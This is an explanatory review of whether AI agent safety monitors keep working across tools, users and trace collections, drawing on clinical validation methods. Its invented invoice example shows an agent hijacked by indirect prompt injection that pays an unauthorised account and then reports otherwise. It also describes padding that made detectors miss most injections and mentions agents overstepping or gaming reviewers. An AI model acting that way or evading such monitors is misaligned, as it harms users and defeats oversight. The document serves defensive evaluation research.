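# Whether agent safety monitors transfer across tools, users and deployment settings

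## Agent monitors, traces and external validation

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools, for example to read mail, search files, run commands or make payments. It uses the result of each call in its next step. An agent safety monitor, also called a guardrail or guard model, is a model, a prompt or a set of rules that reads the record of this activity and flags what looks harmful. Developers usually test a monitor on one collection of records, and companies then run it on other tools, for other users, under other rules about what an agent may do. Medicine has already worked on the question of whether good test results predict good results in a new setting, because doctors use risk models built from another hospital's patients. Much of the medical method carries over to agents, but some of it doesn't.

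### What a monitor reads and when it acts

A trace is the record of one agent session. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) defines it as a sequence of steps, each made of a tool name, the arguments the agent passed to the tool, and the result the tool returned. *ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a set of 1,000 synthetic traces for testing monitors, also includes the user's requests and the agent's replies in each trace.

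An invented trace shows the parts. An employee of a small firm asks an agent to check an invoice from a supplier, Brandt Paper, against the purchase order and to report any difference. The agent makes three calls:

| Step | Tool | Arguments | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | read_email | sender: Brandt Paper | Invoice for €1,840, with a line asking for payment today to a new account ending 3307 |
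| 2 | lookup_order | order 5512 | Order for €1,840; supplier's account on file ends 9120 |
| 3 | send_payment | €1,840 to account ending 3307 | Paid |

It then replies that the invoice matches the order and that it has settled the bill.

Suppose an employee asks an agent only to check an invoice, but the agent pays it, using an account number that an outsider planted in the email. This attack is known as indirect prompt injection. No single line of the trace looks alarming, and the supplier and amount are both correct. Jiao and Anderson (2026), in *Agent Safety from Within*, use a similar invoice case to separate harmful content, which is visible in the text, from unsafe tool use, which depends on whether an action fits the interaction that led to it. They gave three open guard models pairs of traces with identical messages and final actions, where only the description of the called tool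 differed. The models' output scores identified the unsafe trace no more often than chance. On pairs that differed in harmful content, they were right more than 70% of the time.

Now suppose the employee had written "check the invoice and pay it if it matches", and the agent had paid the account on file. The tools, their order and the amount would be the same, but the session would be harmless. A harmless session that resembles a harmful one is called a hard negative.

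Monitors differ in how much of the trace they receive. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a monitor for the company's coding agent that reads only the user's messages and the tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's own prose so that the agent cannot persuade the monitor to approve an action, and removes tool results because they can contain planted instructions (a separate probe scans those results). On the invoice trace, such a monitor would receive a request to check and a call to pay, which should be enough to flag the payment. But if the employee had authorised the payment, the monitor could not detect that the money was going to the wrong account, since both account numbers first appear in tool results. Anthropic accepts that the monitor can't tell whether the agent looked a value up or made it up.

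When a monitor acts matters as much. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of agent records, sorts monitors into those that check before, during and after execution. Claude Code's monitor checks an action beforehand, and the action runs only if it passes. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on several subscription plans would run this way from August 2026. OpenAI has a similar monitor for its coding agent, Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with 10,000 actions. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside a sandbox (a closed-off area that limits the damage an agent can do) and never reached the monitor. The monitor reviewed the other 720 and denied 7.

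*AgentDoG 1.5* (2026) collects the trace while the agent works and holds back the final reply until a guard model has evaluated the whole session. Abbasi and colleagues study a plain audit, in which a detector scores each session once, after it ends, and any session that triggers an alert goes to an analyst.

In the invoice example, a check before step 3 saves the €1,840. A check on the final reply happens after the money has left, and the audit reports the loss later. All three could have the same measured recall. A test collection can serve more than one of these uses. *AgentDrift* (2026), a set of synthetic hijacked sessions, marks the corrupted steps, so a test can also measure how early an alarm would have been justified.

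### Trained and prompted monitors

Developers train a monitor by fitting its parameters to labelled traces. The model can be very small. One detector that Abbasi and colleagues tested is a logistic regression (a weighted sum turned into a probability) on how often each tool occurs and ten simple features, such as session length. Jiao and Anderson run the trace through a frozen language model and fit a similar weighted sum to the model's internal activations. Other developers fine-tune an entire language model on traces.

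A prompted monitor is a general-purpose model with written instructions. AlignmentCheck, a prompt released by Meta, tells a model to compare each new action with the user's request and the agent's earlier actions, and to decide whether the agent is now serving some other purpose. The Claude Code and Codex monitors are also prompted models. The Codex monitor returns a reason with its decision so that the agent can try another approach.

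Whether a monitor is trained or prompted matters for transfer because the cases used to train a monitor can be identified, while it is much harder to tell which cases were already in the training data of a prompted model.

### Counting right and wrong flags

Suppose a company scores 1,000 finished sessions from 0 to 1 and flags every session at or above a threshold of 0.7. People then read all the sessions and decide which were harmful.

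| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 38 | 78 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 912 | 922 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of harmful sessions that the monitor flags, here 40 of 50, or 80%. The false-negative rate is the share of harmful sessions it misses, 10 of 50, or 20%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless sessions it flags, 38 of 950, or 4%. Precision is the share of flagged sessions that were harmful, 40 of 78, or 51%.

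Recall and the false-positive rate each use one column of the table. Precision mixes the two columns, so it depends on how common harm is. With prevalence π (the harmful share), recall R and false-positive rate F,

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F).

If the company had 5 harmful sessions in 1,000 instead of 50, and R and F stayed the same, the monitor's precision would drop from 51% to about 9%.

A precision figure is therefore hard to interpret without the prevalence of unsafe traces. In ATBench, Li and colleagues labelled 497 of the 1,000 traces unsafe, so a monitor that flagged everything would have 49.7% precision and perfect recall. AgentDoG, a guard model trained on agent traces, reached 59.2% precision with 88.9% recall, a modest gain over flagging everything. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, given a prompt, reached 68.5% precision with 87.1% recall. Llama Guard 3, which Meta trained to moderate chat,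 had the highest precision of these, 85.7%, but it flagged few traces and caught only 3.8% of the unsafe ones.

Changing the threshold changes the counts in the table. At 0.4, the invented monitor might flag 47 of the 50 harmful sessions and 190 of the 950 harmless ones, for a recall of 94%, a false-positive rate of 20% and precision near 20%. AUROC, the area under the curve that plots recall against the false-positive rate, summarizes performance across all thresholds. It equals the chance that a randomly picked harmful session scores higher than a randomly picked harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Medical researchers call it the c-statistic.

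Error rates also depend on whether they are measured per action or per session. Anthropic reports them for single actions, while Abbasi and colleagues count sessions. AlignmentCheck's released rule flags a session if it flags any step, so each further step adds another chance of a false alarm. Under this rule, a monitor that wrongly flags 1% of harmless actions would flag about 40% of harmless 50-action sessions, if its errors were independent.

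None of these numbers measures calibration, which is how well scores match the actual rate of harm. Among 100 sessions with a score of 0.3, about 30 should turn out harmful. Halving every score in the earlier example leaves the AUROC unchanged, because the sessions stay in the same order, but a threshold of 0.7 then flags nothing. Recalibration can fix this by adjusting the scores or the threshold without changing the order. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) found that the guard models Qwen3Guard and WildGuard were among the best classifiers it compared, but the confidence they assigned to their verdicts was less reliable than LLaDA-Guard's.

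### Internal and external validation in medicine

A clinical prediction model uses several predictors, such as age, blood pressure and family history, to estimate the risk that a person has a disease or will suffer some outcome. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024) count more than 300 such models for cardiovascular disease and more than 600 for the course of covid-19. Doctors routinely use very few of them. Collins and colleagues say one reason is that developers often fail to test a model fairly on the patients it is meant for.

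Internal validation tests a model on the population that supplied its development data. The developer may set aside part of the data at random, or repeatedly refit the model on some of the cases and test it on the others. This catches overfitting, where a model has learned chance patterns in its development data, but provides little evidence of how the model would perform at another hospital. Researchers often call a randomly held-out portion "independent". Collins and colleagues object to this because both portions come from one source. The same objection applies to a monitor trained on four fifths of a trace collection and tested on the remaining fifth, however large the collection.

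External validation tests a model on data that was not used to develop it. Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, set two conditions that matter for monitors. The tester must apply the model as its developers specified it, without refitting, and the test data must contain only the information the model will have when it is used. For example, if doctors will use a model before surgery to predict death afterwards, it must be tested without measurements from the operation. Likewise, a monitor that decides whether send_payment may run should not be given the word "Paid" or the closing message in which the agent admits to paying the bill.

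An external test is easier when the new patients closely resemble the original ones. Such a test shows reproducibility, while a test on a different population or setting shows transportability. *Artificial intelligence models for predicting acute kidney injury*, a systematic review, found that only a third of its studies had any external validation, and that where both internal and external AUROC were available, the external figure was often 0.05 to 0.1 lower. In *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) cite a study of 104 cardiovascular models whose median c-statistic fell from 0.76 in the development data to 0.64 in external data. Adjusting for differences in patient characteristics raised the external figure to 0.68, so about a third of the loss came from testing on patients who were more alike, and therefore harder to rank,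 rather than from faults in the models.

### Why no model is ever "validated"

In *The validation of prediction models deserves more recognition*, Mansmann and Ön (2025) repeat the usual definition that validating a model means establishing that it works satisfactorily for patients other than those whose data were used to develop it. Van Calster and colleagues give three reasons why they think this can never be established once and for all.

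Patient populations vary between medical centres. In a study of ovarian tumours at 17 centres in seven countries, 26% of patients at specialist cancer centres had a malignant tumour, compared with 10% at the other centres. Mean age at the nine largest centres ranged from 43 to 56. Every model in the study ranked patients more accurately at the specialist centres.

Hospitals also measure things differently, and a model can come to depend on how one hospital does it. One team trained a model to find hip fractures in X-rays and got a c-statistic of 0.78 on randomly held-out images. The c-statistic fell to 0.67 when the researchers compared fracture and non-fracture cases matched on age, sex and similar variables. When they also matched on the scanner and on how urgently a doctor had ordered the image, it was 0.52, barely better than guessing. Outcomes are measured too, and experts can disagree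 about them. Seven expert radiologists who looked for pneumonia in 100 chest X-rays agreed completely on 52 of them. Even more careful measurement can cause problems, because a model built on rough readings may do worse at a new hospital that takes careful ones.

Populations and measurements also change over time. EuroSCORE predicts death in hospital after heart surgery. In British and Irish data from 2001 to 2011, observed mortality fell from 4.1% to 2.8% while the model's average predicted mortality rose from 5.6% to 7.6%. Its c-statistic, which measures how well it ranks patients by risk, stayed between 0.79 and 0.85, so anyone who tracked only that measure would have missed the growing overprediction.

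Van Calster and colleagues call for more validation studies, in more places, with less weight on any one. They grant that good results from tens of varied sites would be reassuring, but would not guarantee good results at the next site. Collins and colleagues are slightly less strict, and say an immediate external test may not be necessary if the development data are large and represent the target population, and the internal validation was sound. Those conditions look hard to meet for most monitors. The traces in ATBench and AgentDrift are synthetic, and Li and colleagues warn against treating theirs as equivalent to the traces of deployed agents.

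### From patients to sessions

The medical terms translate as follows.

| Medicine | Monitoring | In the invoice example |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | Session, or a single action | The employee's request and the three calls |
| Hospital | Site: one deployment with its own tools, users, rules and labelling | The firm |
| Predictor | Logged field | Tool name, amount, account number |
| Diagnosis | Harm label | A reviewer's finding that nobody authorised the payment |
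| Treatment | Blocking | Refusing send_payment |

Most of this fits well, but the diagnosis row fits less closely than it appears to, because a site's own rules help decide what counts as harm. Suppose the agent, asked only to run a check, had paid the account on file. That payment would be unauthorised at this firm, but the same trace would be harmless at a firm whose standing policy is that agents settle every matching invoice.

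When a monitor blocks a payment, nobody observes whether the payment would have caused a loss, so a correct block can look like a false alarm. The same problem arises in medicine when doctors act on a high predicted risk and prevent the event, which makes the prediction look wrong afterwards. Blocking also changes the rest of the session. Trębacz and colleagues report that after a denial, Codex goes on to find an acceptable solution in more than half of cases.

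The comparison with clinical models is limited because they output a risk, while many monitors output only a verdict. *ProbGuard* (2026) notes this about Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma, two common guard models. Without a score, testers cannot check calibration or adjust a threshold. They can sometimes recover a score, as Abbasi and colleagues did by taking the probability that an open model assigned to the word "true" in its verdict. For a commercial model, they counted the flagged steps instead, which gives a much coarser ranking. Developers can also shift a prompted monitor's verdicts by rewording its prompt. Claude Code's monitor runs in two stages on the same input, with only the last instruction changed. The fast stage is instructed to "err on the side of blocking", and the slower one to reason carefully. This works somewhat like having two thresholds, though nobody can set it to a chosen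 error rate in advance.

Prompted monitors also lack a development population, which makes it unclear what counts as an external test. AlignmentCheck was not trained on AgentDrift or on AgentDojo, another collection of agent sessions. But Meta had evaluated the prompt on AgentDojo, and Abbasi and colleagues ran it on a model from the same Llama 3.3 70B family as the one that generated the AgentDrift traces. Anthropic tuned the first stage of its monitor on the same 52 real cases of overreach that it uses to report the miss rate. A test of a prompted monitor is therefore external only if the data played no part in writing, tuning or choosing the prompt, and even then the underlying model may have seen the data in training. The model is as much a part of the monitor as the prompt is. With AlignmentCheck's wording held fixed, Llama 3.3 flagged 22% of the harmless AgentDrift sessions and Claude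 Sonnet 5.5 flagged 31%.

The most serious difference from medical diagnosis is that attackers can deliberately evade detection. Abbasi and colleagues assume an attacker who does not adapt to the detector, and only one of the eleven evaluations they audited tested attackers who do. They then tried a crude adaptation on their own detectors by adding 1,200 characters of padding to the planted text. Recall fell from 77% to 3% for the logistic regression and from 68% to zero for a neural network that reads the sequence of calls. They did not check whether the padded injections would still fool an agent, so the results show that padding reduces detection but not that the padded attacks would succeed.

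Defenders also update their monitors, and earlier test figures then describe only the old version. Anthropic had the safety company Apollo Research attack its monitor, strengthened the monitor against the attacks that worked, and had Apollo test it again with attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The miss rate across both sets of attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

Agents can cause harm without an attacker. Anthropic lists four causes of a dangerous action: an agent that oversteps in trying to help, an honest mistake, a prompt injection, and a model pursuing goals of its own. Anthropic tunes its monitor mainly to catch overstepping and mistakes. An agent that misreads "clean up old branches" and deletes shared work isn't trying to evade the monitor, and the medical comparison fits such sessions fairly well, at least until the first denial. The agent then receives the reason and may try again,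 and Trębacz and colleagues watch for attempts to game the reviewer.

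## From one collection of traces to another

A monitor's test result can carry over to a second collection of traces in two senses. The score may stay about the same, for example an AUROC of about 0.9 on both collections. Or every score may change while the monitors' ranking doesn't. In that case a company could still use the published test to choose a monitor, but not to estimate how many attacks it would miss.

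On the evidence so far, trained monitors' scores don't carry over from one collection of traces to another, and in one careful test they fell to the level of guessing. The ranking of monitors carries over only roughly. Monitors that do poorly on one collection mostly do poorly on others, but which of the good monitors ranks first often changes.

### An experiment with two collections

In the most direct test, Abbasi and colleagues trained detectors on AgentDrift and ran them unchanged on AgentDojo. Both collections cover indirect prompt injection, and the detector has to find the sessions in which the agent obeyed the planted instructions.

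AgentDrift holds 12,536 synthetic traces from five areas of work: email, banking, web, coding and medicine. Llama 3.3 70B wrote all of them, and no tool occurs in more than one area. In 5,536 traces the attack succeeds. *DriftNet* (2026), which proposes a detector for this collection, describes three patterns: some agents serve the attacker in every step after the injection, some comply for a step or two and then recover, and some continue their task and act on the injection several steps later. In another 1,500 traces, the agent resists the attack. The rest are 4,000 ordinary harmless sessions and 1,500 hard negatives, such as a genuine security warning that the agent must handle. According to *AgentDrift*, even the language model that screened the traces misjudged the hard negatives.

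The AgentDojo traces record five commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google using office, travel, banking and Slack tools. Abbasi and colleagues counted an attacked run as compromised if AgentDojo's own check found that the attacker had reached the goal. After dropping very short runs, they had 2,294 compromised and 392 harmless traces, and set aside 4,987 runs in which the attack failed. Only 7 of AgentDojo's 67 tools also occur in AgentDrift, and about 70% of the test traces contain no tool that appeared in the detectors' training data.

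Abbasi and colleagues trained five detectors. Two are logistic regressions. One uses ten features of the session, such as its length, the share of calls that write or send something, and the average length of a tool's result. The other adds a count of how often each tool occurs. The third is a small recurrent neural network that uses the order of the tool calls. The fourth follows the DriftNet design, whose developers had not released their code. It converts the text of each step into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and passes the sequence to a small transformer. The fifth only counts words and word pairs in the full text, and they included it to find out how far wording alone separates the classes. They also ran Meta's AlignmentCheck prompt, which they did not train, on two models.

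Few earlier studies had tried anything similar. Abbasi and colleagues examined eleven evaluations of trace detectors that had appeared by September 2026. Six contained no test on a second benchmark and no check of whether the detector could have learned the new data. The other five had only part of such a test. Trajectory Guard's developers used outside collections with no harmless traces, so they could measure recall there but not false alarms. Praetor was tested on harmless traces from one source and attacks from another, so any difference between the sources could be mistaken for a difference between harmless and harmful traces. The audit also found that attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples and that nobody had varied this share. It used targeted searches, not a systematic review, so it may have missed some studies.

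### What happened on the second collection

| Detector | AUROC on AgentDrift | AUROC on AgentDojo after training on AgentDrift | AUROC on AgentDojo after training there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, session features | 0.830 | 0.482 | 0.741 |
| Logistic regression, session features and tool counts | 0.879 | 0.473 | 0.797 |
| Recurrent network | 0.936 | 0.513 | 0.840 |
| Step embeddings (DriftNet design) | 0.998 | 0.481 | 0.956 |
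| Word counts | 0.999 | 0.520 | 0.996 |
| AlignmentCheck on Llama 3.3 (untrained) | 0.856 | 0.930 | – |
| AlignmentCheck on Claude Sonnet 5.5 (untrained) | 0.817 | 0.934 | – |

None of the five trained detectors ranked AgentDojo traces better than chance. At the threshold from its training data, the regression with tool counts flagged 22.4% of the harmless traces and 22.5% of the compromised ones.

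The last column helps separate two possible explanations for a figure near 0.5. The detector may have learned something that holds only in AgentDrift, in which case the remedy would be more varied training data. Or its inputs may contain too little information about AgentDojo's attacks, in which case it would need different inputs, not more training. To tell these apart, Abbasi and colleagues trained the same designs inside AgentDojo and tested them there on unseen user tasks. They treated a design as able to learn AgentDojo if, among other conditions, its AUROC reached 0.80. The recurrent network, the step embeddings and the word counts passed, so their near-chance results are failures of transfer. The plain regression did not pass, and the regression with tool counts fell 0.003 short of the threshold. The researchers finalised this rule after they knew the results, so it is hard to tell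 from such a small miss whether that design can learn AgentDojo.

The control is also a somewhat easy test, because it kept user tasks apart between training and test but the same attacker goals could occur in both. When Abbasi and colleagues separated the goals instead, the scores for the two regressions and the recurrent network fell to between 0.645 and 0.719, while the score for word counts stayed at 0.987.

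The choice of test traces can also make the same detectors appear to transfer weakly instead of not at all. When the 4,987 failed attacks are added to the test set as harmless sessions, the AUROC of the transferred recurrent network rises from 0.513 to 0.645, and that of the other trained detectors rises to between 0.57 and 0.63. This is because the detectors happen to give failed attacks lower scores than ordinary harmless runs.

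AgentDrift and AgentDojo differ in their tools, their tasks, the models that produced the traces, how the attacks were written, and the definition of a compromised session. Abbasi and colleagues say they can't tell which of these differences caused the failure, but they could rule out the mix of agents. GPT-4o produced 81% of the compromised AgentDojo traces, yet reweighting them to match the harmless ones left the regression with tool counts at 0.486. They also studied only one pair of collections, in one direction. Moving a monitor between two email assistants at the same company would be a much smaller change, so the result is better evidence that a complete failure can happen than of what usually happens.

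AlignmentCheck did better on AgentDojo than on AgentDrift. The question in its prompt, whether the agent still serves the user's request, stays the same when the tools and wording change. It also separated successful attacks from failed ones fairly well, flagging 21% of the failed attacks when it ran on Llama and 6% on Claude, compared with 31% for the word-count detector trained inside AgentDojo. Abbasi and colleagues think its transfer is consistent with judging something closer to the behaviour of interest, but they did not design the study to show this. Meta's earlier use of AgentDojo to evaluate the prompt may also have inflated the AgentDojo result. Despite the good ranking, most alerts from the Llama version would be false at a low attack rate.

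### How a detector can be nearly perfect and useless

The word-count detector scored 0.999 on one collection and 0.520 on the other. Abbasi and colleagues found that this happened because each category of trace in AgentDrift was written from its own template, so the wording reveals the category. For example, the token "2026" has nothing to do with hijacking, but it occurs in 74% of the plain harmless training traces, 85% of the failed attacks, 5% of the successful attacks and none of the hard negatives. Removing every digit from the text barely changed the AUROC, because many other template words also reveal the category.

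AgentDojo has a similar weakness. Five fixed attack phrases occur in 99.6% of the compromised traces and in none of the harmless ones. A rule that searches only for those phrases has an AUROC of 0.998, though it would also flag 95% of the attacks that failed.

Researchers call this shortcut learning, in which a model learns a feature that separates the classes in its training data but isn't what it was meant to detect. The hip-fracture model described by Van Calster and colleagues is a medical example. Matching gives both groups the same values of a variable, so the model can't use that variable to tell them apart. After matching removed the influence of the scanner and the urgency of the order, the model did little better than chance. The smaller drop after matching on patients' traits alone isn't necessarily a fault, because age and recent falls are relevant to fracture risk. A random held-out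 test could not have revealed the shortcut, because the held-out images came from the same scanners and ordering habits.

The nearest equivalent for traces is to make the harmless and harmful examples alike in everything except the harm. Abbasi and colleagues recommend that hard negatives share the templates of attacked traces. In *StepGuard*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) apply a version of this to training data. They generate an unsafe trace, keep everything before the risky step, and write two safe continuations, one in which the agent refuses and one in which it finds a safe way to finish. They add a separate harmless session with the same tools, so that a monitor can't treat a tool's presence as a sign of danger. This removes some of the shortcuts a monitor could learn, but traces generated by one process can still share patterns that real sessions lack.

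A shortcut learned from one collection can also point the wrong way in another. In AgentDrift, attacked sessions tend to have shorter tool results, and average result length has the largest weight in the regression on session features. In AgentDojo, compromised sessions have slightly longer results than harmless ones. A detector that relies on short results as a sign of attack is therefore pushed toward the wrong answer in AgentDojo, which is worse than having no cue.

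AgentDrift and AgentDojo differ in many ways, but an experiment in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) changes only the language model that plays the customer in customer-service sessions. The monitors in this experiment look for tasks that the agent quietly fails to complete, not for harmful acts. One monitor measures how far the text of a session lies from the text of successful sessions. Its AUROC was 0.805 when GPT-4o wrote the customer's lines and 0.547 when a smaller open model wrote them. Under the same change, the AUROC of a monitor that used the agent's internal activations rose from 0.781 to 0.810. Naagarajan and Streif also found that session length was a cue that reversed between types of task, with failed sessions longer than successful ones in airline tasks and slightly shorter in retail tasks.

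A change unrelated to the agent's conduct can remove most of a text monitor's apparent skill. The test used simulated customers, and real users might differ from one another more or less than two language models do.

### Leaving out one collection at a time

The result from a single new collection may be unusual. If several collections are available, a researcher can train on all but one, test on the one left out, and repeat until each has been left out once. Van Calster and colleagues recommend the same procedure for clinical models, with hospitals or studies in place of collections.

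Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, studied this kind of transfer in classifiers of malicious prompts. These classifiers judge a single input rather than a whole trace, so the results are only indirect evidence about agent monitors. Fomin collected 18 datasets with about 105,000 samples, including jailbreaks, emails with planted instructions, ordinary questions and Enron business emails. He ran each sample through Llama 3.1 8B and fitted a logistic regression to the model's internal activations.

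The AUROC was 0.996 with ordinary cross-validation, which mixes the datasets and splits them at random, but 0.912 when each dataset was left out in turn. For the other three language models tested fully, it fell by between 8.0 and 16.5 points.

The AUROC of 0.912 is an average, and results varied widely between datasets. For the six datasets that came with an official test split, Fomin compared accuracy on held-out samples with accuracy when the whole dataset was absent from training. Accuracy fell from 97.9% to 96.7% on the safeguard dataset and from 94.5% to 69.1% on jayavibhav. The results also depended on the underlying model. A classifier built on Llama 3.1 8B caught 98.9% of the attacks in InjecAgent, a dataset of instructions hidden in tool results, without having trained on them, while the same method on Qwen 3.5 2B caught none.

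Eleven of the datasets contain only malicious or only harmless samples, so any feature that identifies one of these datasets also reveals the label. Another classifier identified the correct dataset 96.6% of the time. Fomin does not conclude that this explains the whole gap, since the gap was 12.5 points on datasets that contain both classes in reasonable proportion.

He also looked for the shortcuts one by one. For this he used a version of the classifier whose inputs are more interpretable features of the activations. If feature j has weight *w*ⱼ in the full classifier and *w*ⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ when dataset i is left out, its retention is

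*r*ⱼ = minimum over i of *w*ⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / *w*ⱼ.

A feature with retention near 1 matters about equally whichever dataset is missing, while one with retention near or below zero gets its weight from one particular dataset. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 had retention below 0.5 (a cutoff of 0.3 would halve that count, and 0.7 would double it). But deleting those 14 changed the AUROC by only 0.1 point, because other features compensated for the loss. Seven standard remedies, such as reweighting the samples or training the classifier to ignore which dataset a sample came from, did no better, with effects ranging from a loss of 1.75 points to a gain of 0.7.

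Fomin's results also limit how much we can conclude from AlignmentCheck's success. He tried four wordings of a prompt that asks Llama to judge inputs, and they caught between 11% and 93% of planted instructions. The wording that caught 93% also flagged 91% of the harmless emails in one dataset and 41% of the harmless questions in another. A prompted monitor has no training set to overfit, but its error rates can still differ widely between collections.

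The closest counterpart for whole agent traces is a test by Jiao and Anderson, who left out each of six collections in turn. They report macro-F1, which is the average of the F1 scores for harmful and harmless traces. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Flipping a coin gives a macro-F1 of about 50 on an evenly split collection. The table shows the results for their best detector, which uses the activations of a frozen Qwen model at several layers.

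| Collection | Macro-F1 when part of it was in training | Macro-F1 when all of it was left out |
|---|---|---|
| R-Judge | 97.0 | 89.4 |
| ASSEBench | 89.8 | 84.3 |
| ATBench | 94.5 | 58.7 |
| OpenAgentSafety | 72.7 | 57.3 |
| AgentDojo | 76.9 | 56.2 |
| TraceSafe | 86.5 | 48.3 |
| Mean | 86.2 | 65.7 |

The two columns come from different sets of test traces, but that probably explains little of the difference between them. AgentDoG, a guard model that Jiao and Anderson ran without retraining, had a mean of 62.3 on one set and 61.1 on the other. The fall of about 20 points is therefore mostly due to leaving the collection out of training. Even with it left out, the detector scored slightly higher than AgentDoG.

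Performance fell least on R-Judge and ASSEBench. AgentDoG also had its best scores on these two, so they may be easier, in which case transferring to them is weak evidence that a monitor will transfer elsewhere. Fomin points out that if the collections resemble one another, leaving one out underestimates how much performance will fall in actual use. If they are unlike real traffic, the estimate could be wrong in either direction.

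### Whether the order of monitors carries over

In the experiment by Abbasi and colleagues, the ranking of the monitors changed from one collection to the other, which matters more when choosing a monitor than a 20-point fall shared by all of them. The word counter came first of seven on AgentDrift, where the two versions of AlignmentCheck came fifth and last. On AgentDojo, the two versions of AlignmentCheck came first and second, far ahead of the word counter and the other monitors.

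That is an extreme case, because AgentDrift favored the detectors trained on it. A fairer comparison would test many monitors on several collections. *AgentDoG* (2026) does this, reporting the accuracy of 20 systems on R-Judge, ASSE-Safety (a part of ASSEBench) and ATBench. The systems include prompted general-purpose models, guard models for chat, and three versions of AgentDoG.

The rank correlations below are our own calculation from those accuracies. The method is to rank the systems on each collection, take the difference d between each system's two ranks, and compute

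ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of systems. Identical orders give 1, unrelated orders about 0 and opposite orders −1. For R-Judge and ASSE-Safety the squared differences add up to 221, which with 20 systems gives 0.83.

| Pair of collections | All 20 systems | The nine best on R-Judge |
|---|---|---|
| R-Judge and ASSE-Safety | 0.83 | −0.28 |
| R-Judge and ATBench | 0.81 | 0.02 |
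| ASSE-Safety and ATBench | 0.90 | 0.67 |

Much of the agreement in the left column comes from the bottom of the table, where chat guards such as ShieldGemma, which a buyer would have rejected anyway, flagged almost nothing on any collection. Among the nine best systems on R-Judge, ranking there does not help predict ranking on the other two collections. Some of the drop in correlation is a statistical effect, because correlations tend to be weaker among systems with similar scores. With only nine systems, a coefficient of −0.28 also can't be distinguished from zero.

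Gemini 3 Flash, for example, had the highest accuracy on R-Judge, 95.2%, but came eighth on both ASSE-Safety and ATBench. Its recall was 92% on R-Judge, 63% on ASSE-Safety and 52% on ATBench. A company that chose it for its R-Judge result would miss almost half of the unsafe sessions if its sessions resembled ATBench's. The best system on ATBench, the 4B version of AgentDoG, missed about 4%.

AgentDoG's lead on ATBench came on traces that its developers made with the same generating process as its training data, though with a separate set of tools. *BraveGuard* (2026), which describes a competing guard model, points out that the traces also have the layout AgentDoG met in training. The test is therefore closer to internal validation than the word "held-out" suggests. When Zheng and colleagues tested the same 4B model on ATBench, its accuracy was 61.9%, compared with 92.8% in AgentDoG's own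 paper. The most likely reason is that the benchmark changed. AgentDoG's developers used a version with 500 traces, and the one Li and colleagues published has 1,000. The precision and recall that Li and colleagues report for AgentDoG on those 1,000 traces imply an accuracy of about 64%. If the change of version explains the gap, AgentDoG's accuracy fell by about 30 points between two editions of the same benchmark.

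Zheng and colleagues' comparison has other signs that monitors do better on data from their own developers. TS-Guard, which comes from the team that built TS-Bench, reached 91.7% accuracy on the TS-Bench-Dojo part of that collection, while AgentDoG reached 53.7%. On R-Judge, AgentDoG scored higher, at 88.7% to TS-Guard's 78.6%. The task differs as well as the data, because monitors judge a single step in TS-Bench and a whole session in R-Judge. Llama Guard 3, which was near the bottom on whole sessions, had the highest accuracy of any system on the TS-Bench-Harm part, at 82.2%. Perhaps the harm there is easier to recognize from the text, which is what a chat guard is designed to do.

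*UniGuard* (2026) reports strong results for a small guard model on three collections, including ATBench, but cautions that these results do not guarantee safety in arbitrary future deployments. The same caution seems right for any table of results like this.

Rankings on one set of agent traces are a weak guide to rankings on another, and chat safety rankings appear to be no guide at all to performance on agent traces. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *TraceSafe*, tested 13 general-purpose models and 7 specialised guards on more than 1,000 agent traces that cover 12 kinds of risk, from prompt injection to made-up facts. Performance on the traces had a correlation of 0.79 with the models' benchmark scores for handling structured data, such as the nested format in which agents write tool calls, but a correlation close to zero with their scores for resisting jailbreaks. The general-purpose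 models consistently beat the specialised guards. These results suggest that a monitor that can't follow a trace's format is unlikely to be able to apply what it learned about harm. A correlation across 20 models can't prove this, since models that parse well may also be better at many other things.

Results on attacks may also be a poor guide to how well a monitor detects harm without an attacker. *HINTBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) contains traces in which the user is honest, the tools work as described, and the agent goes wrong on its own, for instance by sending private notes to the wrong contact. The traces average 24 steps, against about 5 in R-Judge. Wang and colleagues ran six guard models with their original prompts on the 536 synthetic traces, 400 of them risky. The best guard, ShieldAgent, had a macro-F1 of 53. Claude Sonnet 4.6, with a prompt written for this task, reached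 80. The guards might also have done better with an adapted prompt, so the comparison applies only to guards used with their original prompts.

AgentDoG and ShieldAgent rank differently depending on the measure. On R-Judge, the 7B version of AgentDoG beats ShieldAgent by more than ten points of accuracy. On HINTBench, it trails ShieldAgent by five points of macro-F1 but leads on accuracy, with 73% against 67%. That accuracy lead is misleading because flagging every trace would give 75%, and AgentDoG flagged nearly all of them.

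Wang and colleagues also rebuilt 60 traces, half of them risky, from patterns that audits had found in a company's real office agents. GPT-5.5, ninth of the 13 general-purpose models on the synthetic traces, tied for first with ShieldAgent on these, at a macro-F1 of about 78. They warn against ranking models on so small a sample, since one misjudged trace changes accuracy by 1.7 points. Still, these traces are the closest to real use in any of the comparisons above, and ShieldAgent had scored only 53 on synthetic sessions. Synthetic traces can evidently underestimate as well as overestimate how well a monitor will do in a particular workplace.

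## The mix of sessions and the rarity of harm

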